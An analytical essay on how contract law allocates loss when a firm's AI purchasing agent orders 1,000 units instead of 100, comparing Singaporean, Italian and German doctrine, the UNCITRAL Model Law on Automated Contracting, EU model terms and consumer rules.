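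A smart contract that makes breach impossible protects the seller against a buyer who won't pay, but it could harm a buyer whose agent ordered the wrong amount. If a smart contract had carried out the 1,000-unit order, it would have paid the seller €48,000 before anyone at the buyer's firm noticed the error.

Other proactive measures suit AI agents better because they do not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. The buyer could have its ordering software reject any order above 120 units, whatever the agent's reasons. *Agent Money Benchmark* recommends similar checks on prices and receipts before payment. A right to cancel at a fixed cost would work for any error, including an unwanted choice that the law of mistake would not cover. The seller would have to agree to this right and would probably charge for it.

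Reputation is less useful because a firm can replace its agent's model overnight. A seller may have learned that the agent was unreliable with the old model, but that is weak evidence of how it will behave with the new one.

### Who pays for the 900 surplus units

The buyer needed 100 units and got 1,000. The 900 surplus units cost €43,200 at €48 each. If the buyer can resell them for only €30 each, it recovers €27,000 and loses €16,200.

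If the contract stands, the buyer bears that loss. Refusing delivery might not help, because the seller could resell the units and claim the difference in price as damages.

If the buyer can avoid the contract for mistake, the buyer returns the units and the seller returns the money. Italian law would let the seller keep the contract in force for the 100 units the buyer meant to order, so that only the surplus is in dispute. The seller then loses up to €16,200 compared with the deal it thought it had. But it may lose much less, since a components dealer can often resell the units at close to full price. Undoing the order early may therefore reduce the total loss as well as shift it from the buyer to the seller.

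The buyer could struggle to get this far. Under the *Quoine* majority's approach, it would have to show that whoever set up the seller's system knew, or should have known, that so large an order could only be a mistake. The buyer might fail even under Mance's test, because a price 250 times the market rate is almost certainly an error, but a customer who orders ten times the usual quantity may just be stocking up. The buyer's prospects look better under Italian or German law. In Italy, it could argue that a careful seller would have checked the order history. In Germany, that history could also spare the buyer from compensating the seller.

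The buyer can seek compensation from the software provider only after paying. The buyer would need to show that the provider broke their contract or was negligent, which is easier when the software has a coding error than when it makes a choice the buyer didn't want. Software contracts also often cap the provider's liability. One case in the table assumes a cap of €6,000, and another assumes a right to cancel the surplus for 5% of its price.

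| Outcome | Buyer loses | Seller loses | Provider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract stands | €16,200 | €0 | €0 |
| Buyer avoids the surplus for mistake and owes no compensation | €0 | Up to €16,200 | €0 |
| Contract stands and provider is fully liable | €0 | €0 | €16,200 |
| Contract stands and provider's liability is capped | €10,200 | €0 | €6,000 |
| Buyer cancels the surplus for a 5% fee | €2,160 | Up to €14,040 | €0 |

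## Whether existing contract law is enough

People who say that contract law can cope with AI may mean that a court can always reach a decision under the existing rules, that a lawyer could predict the decision, or that it would be fair. These claims need different evidence. In the case of the 1,000-unit order, any court could decide who bears the €16,200 loss. But courts in Singapore, Italy and Germany might decide differently, and a lawyer who correctly predicted all three results might still think one of them unfair.

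In 2018, Poncibò argued that contract law still applies, as default law, to self-executing code. That argument supports only the claim that courts have rules to apply. In 2023, she suggested that consent needs new models, which implies that those rules describe automated agreement badly. The two views are consistent, because a court can hold a deployer to a contract under the old rules even if "consent" is a poor name for switching on a program.

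### Flexible rules and default law

Zhai argues that contract law needs no special regime for AI because its existing principles are flexible enough. Experience so far supports this. The judges in *Quoine* settled a dispute between trading programs using rules about human mistakes, without needing a new statute. But flexibility also makes results harder to predict, because a standard such as "reasonable" covers new facts by leaving the judge a choice.

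AI could also reduce the importance of default law. In a chapter of Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer's *AI-Contracting* (2026), Florian Möslein describes a move from gap-filling to "code-filling". When a contract doesn't mention late delivery, for example, the law supplies a rule. Software that can easily draft a term for every contingency leaves fewer gaps for the law to fill. Möslein also expects default rules to become somewhat less useful as a benchmark for contract terms. German courts, for instance, judge the fairness of a standard term partly by how far it departs from the default rule.

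This would weaken only part of Poncibò's position. Her best examples, such as illegal interest and transfers made under duress, involve rules that parties cannot contract out of, no matter how complete their terms are.

### Predicting what a court will decide

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, explains why the existing rules for online contracts do not fully cover AI. When trade moved online, the problem was the form of the message. Legislators solved it by treating electronic messages as equivalent to paper ones, since a person still decided their content. When an AI system makes the decision, there may be no human decision for its output to be equivalent to. A judge who thinks of consent, error and fault in strictly human terms might not recognise the contract.

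She accepts that some law already goes further. Under a 2005 UN convention on electronic communications, a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because nobody reviewed each step. She considers this rule valuable but not enough for today's AI.

Courts seem unlikely to refuse outright to recognise such contracts, given that Drazdauskas found no court that had serious difficulty with automated contracts. The uncertainty is mostly about unusual orders, where courts may disagree about whose knowledge counts and what a firm should have noticed, as the judges in *Quoine* did. This hardly matters to a firm reordering its usual supplies at the usual price, but it matters more if a firm's agents deal with strangers in several countries, because the firm may not know which country's law will apply.

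### DiMatteo on software that adjusts the terms

In his half of DiMatteo and Poncibò's 2018 article, DiMatteo considers AI that can adjust a contract when circumstances change, and warns that its value judgements may not match those of the parties. He compares this to the agency problem in economics, where someone hired to act for others has different priorities from theirs. He concludes that the danger will require new regulation, through both private law and government rules.

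Under the self-driving contract to keep a factory stocked at the lowest joint cost, the software might calculate that the cheapest plan requires the supplier's staff to work every weekend. The supplier would be in breach if it refused, even though it never agreed to weekend work and cared about more than cost.

DiMatteo expects that such contracts may force lawyers to rethink consent, mutual mistake, the German rule against surprising terms, and unconscionability, the American doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. He doesn't work through each doctrine, but the problem with unconscionability is clear. American courts judge a contract's fairness as of the time the parties made it, when a self-driving contract has hardly any specific terms.

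An English case that Poncibò cites in her half of the article suggests that contract law is more flexible than DiMatteo implies, because it can accept terms that neither party chose. In *Associated British Ports v Tata Steel* (2017), the parties to a long-term licence had agreed that an arbitrator would set new terms if circumstances changed greatly and they could not agree. The court enforced this clause even though it gave the arbitrator no guidance.

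However, an arbitrator is independent and must hear both sides, safeguards that are missing when one party supplies and configures the software. DiMatteo's case for new rules is therefore strongest where one side controls the software, as a business usually does when it deals with consumers. Two firms with similar bargaining power could protect themselves by agreeing on limits to what the software may change.

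### Limits on what people can delegate

Basu and Sahoo (2025), in *Contracting With Artificial Intelligence: Assessing Autonomy under Uncertainty*, challenge the assumption that using AI to make contracts is inherently harmless. They think that removing people from contract-making undermines the theories behind contract law, so courts need a strong reason to enforce the resulting contracts. They would consider the parties' freedom to make their own decisions and contract law's long history of adapting to new technology before deciding how to use AI. That history is also good evidence for Zhai's view, so their argument supports caution more than any particular reform.

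In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) make more specific proposals for EU contract law. They recommend a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on how risky the task is. They also want a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent. They aim to keep people accountable as agents become more autonomous.

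With traffic lights, the buyer's agent might reorder the usual 100 units by itself but need a manager's approval for 1,000. This could be one of Poncibò's "new models of consent", because a person would give more specific consent when more was at stake.

It is hard to say what should happen when an agent ignores a red light. If the contract is void, the seller loses a deal because of a restriction it could not see. If it stands, the traffic light is only an internal control, and the ordinary rules on authority and mistake still decide the case. A statutory list avoids this problem because sellers can read it. But it only works for acts that legislators can name in advance, such as guaranteeing someone else's debts, and they could not name every order that is too large for a particular buyer.

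Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell suggests that parties could restrict the use of automated systems through what she calls "intuitu homini" contracts. A buyer and seller might agree, for example, that a person must confirm any order over €10,000. Both sides would know about this limit, but they would have to agree on it before their systems started trading.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The most developed reform is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024. A model law has no legal force until a state enacts it, and states can change the text when they do. This one covers both programs that follow fixed rules and AI systems whose output nobody can fully predict. In its guide for legislators, UNCITRAL explains that it avoided the word "autonomous" so as not to imply that such systems have a will of their own.

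Like Zhai, UNCITRAL assumes that existing contract law can apply to automated contracts. It wants to remove doubts about how that law applies, and did not try to write a complete code.

Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. The word "solely" means that a party can still object on other grounds, such as fraud or mistake. Article 6 gives similar protection to contracts written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing data, such as a market price.

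Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's output to a person. If they have not, the output counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. A court therefore does not need to decide whether the software is a tool or an agent. It may still be unclear who "uses" an AI agent that a platform runs for a customer, and Lohsse and colleagues discuss whether the user or the operator should be responsible for it.

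Article 8 then limits what the other side can do with an unexpected output. It cannot rely on the output if two conditions are both met:

- The deployer could not reasonably have expected the system's action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

The parties can agree to exclude this rule, and states can leave it out when they adopt the Model Law. In 2023, UNCITRAL's working group considered draft principles on state of mind and liability, but the ten final articles contain no general rule on either. National law must therefore determine whose knowledge counts as a firm's when only its software handled the order.

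### The 1,000-unit order under the Model Law

Under Article 5, the buyer cannot escape the contract merely because nobody looked at the order. Under Article 7, the order is the buyer's act and the confirmation is the seller's. In a state that has left out Article 8, the buyer would have to rely on the national law of mistake.

Article 8 could help the buyer most where the law of mistake helps least, when the agent chose 1,000 units to get a bulk price. Article 8 does not require a mistake, only an action that the buyer could not reasonably have expected, and an order for ten times the instructed quantity probably qualifies. If a manager had typed 1,000 by accident, the system would have acted as expected on that instruction, and the buyer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

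The seller could reply that AI agents often do surprising things, so a buyer that sets no hard limit should expect surprises. The unexpected terms in Gervais and Nay's simulated negotiations provide some support for this reply. Article 8 does not specify whether the buyer must have been able to expect this particular order, or only to expect that something might go wrong. But if a general risk of surprises were enough, the article would protect almost nobody who uses an AI agent. Courts should therefore ask whether the buyer could have expected the particular order, or at least an order of that kind.

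The buyer must also show that the seller should have known the buyer did not expect the order. The *Quoine* majority focused on what the programmer knew or foresaw, whereas a court applying Article 8 would consider all the circumstances, which could include the order history in the seller's records. That history shows that the order was unusual, but it does not prove that the buyer didn't expect it. The buyer has a better chance than under *Quoine* but could still lose.

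If the buyer wins, the seller cannot rely on the order. Article 8 leaves it to national law whether the seller can still insist on selling the 100 units the buyer wanted, and whether the buyer must compensate the seller. The Italian and German rules on mistake differ, so two states could adopt the Model Law and still divide the loss differently.

### Which states have adopted it

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law so far. UNCITRAL (2026) omits it from its September overview of which states have enacted its model laws, and a separate UNCITRAL (2026) review of 2025 lists only enactments of other texts. A state could still have borrowed a few provisions without reporting it.

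Adoption may simply take time. More than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has written a model statute to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer laws, including this one. Some places have earlier rules on automated contracts. Besides the American legislation, Christiane Wendehorst discusses examples from Canada, China and Guernsey in Lohsse and colleagues' volume.

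### Voluntary terms in the European Union

The European Commission has considered integrating the Model Law into EU law, or relying on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. Both were among the options in the discussion paper for its October 2025 forum, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*. The Commission was also waiting for an external study due in 2026.

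The Commission has since pursued the voluntary approach. According to its *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, its Expert Group on AI Contracting was due to start work in July 2026. The group, which includes academics, businesses and lawyers, will help write model contract terms and guidance on choosing AI contracting systems. The Commission is particularly concerned about risks to small and medium-sized firms. It published a final report on contracts for the digital economy in May 2026 and a study on new forms of contracting in June, but does not list legislation among its next steps.

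At its July 2026 session, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), UNCITRAL also told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and other expert bodies on model contract terms for automated contracting. The institute is an independent organisation that drafts proposals for European law.

Model terms would suit firms that trade with each other regularly. The buyer and seller in the example could have agreed a maximum order size, a duty to query unusual orders, or a cancellation fee. But voluntary terms bind only those who accept them. When an AI agent finds a new seller, the two firms may have no earlier agreement, and the agent may accept the seller's standard terms. The parties then still depend on default law, so model terms are a poor substitute for a provision like Article 8.

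The European Law Institute has also written model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. UNCITRAL's Model Law covers contracts made through an automated system, but not the contract to supply the system itself. The institute's rules cover both kinds of contract, according to Möslein in Lohsse and colleagues' volume. This matters when an assistant buys the wrong thing, because the consumer may have a better claim against the company that supplied the assistant than against the shop.

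### Consumers

UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves national consumer protection in place, which in the EU includes a right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. A consumer whose AI agent orders ten times too much printer paper can therefore usually return it without proving a mistake, but the firm that ordered 1,000 components does not have this right.

Other consumer rules work less well when software does the shopping. An EU trader must label the final button on its website with words such as "order with obligation to pay", so that consumers notice they are about to spend money. If an AI agent clicks the button, the consumer may never see the warning.

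In her chapter of DiMatteo and colleagues' 2024 handbook, Poncibò assesses AI-powered platforms under EU consumer law, the AI Act (which regulates AI systems according to risk) and the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms). She identifies gaps and inconsistencies, as well as overlaps in the rules on recommender systems and disclosure. For example, both the Digital Services Act and consumer law require many online marketplaces to explain how they rank products. Yet neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act determines whether consumers are bound by orders their AI agents place.

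In the same handbook, Twigg-Flesner pays close attention to how consumers might control their "digital delegates", for example by changing the software's settings, suspending it or switching it off. He also considers what should follow if the consumer has no chance to intervene before the software makes a contract.

Lawmakers could require such controls instead of creating new consumer rights. A mandatory spending limit or a pause before large purchases would prevent some unwanted orders, whereas a right of withdrawal helps only after the consumer notices the problem. But controls are useful only if people set them sensibly, and someone who delegates shopping to save time may accept the software's default limits. The law would therefore need to regulate those defaults too.
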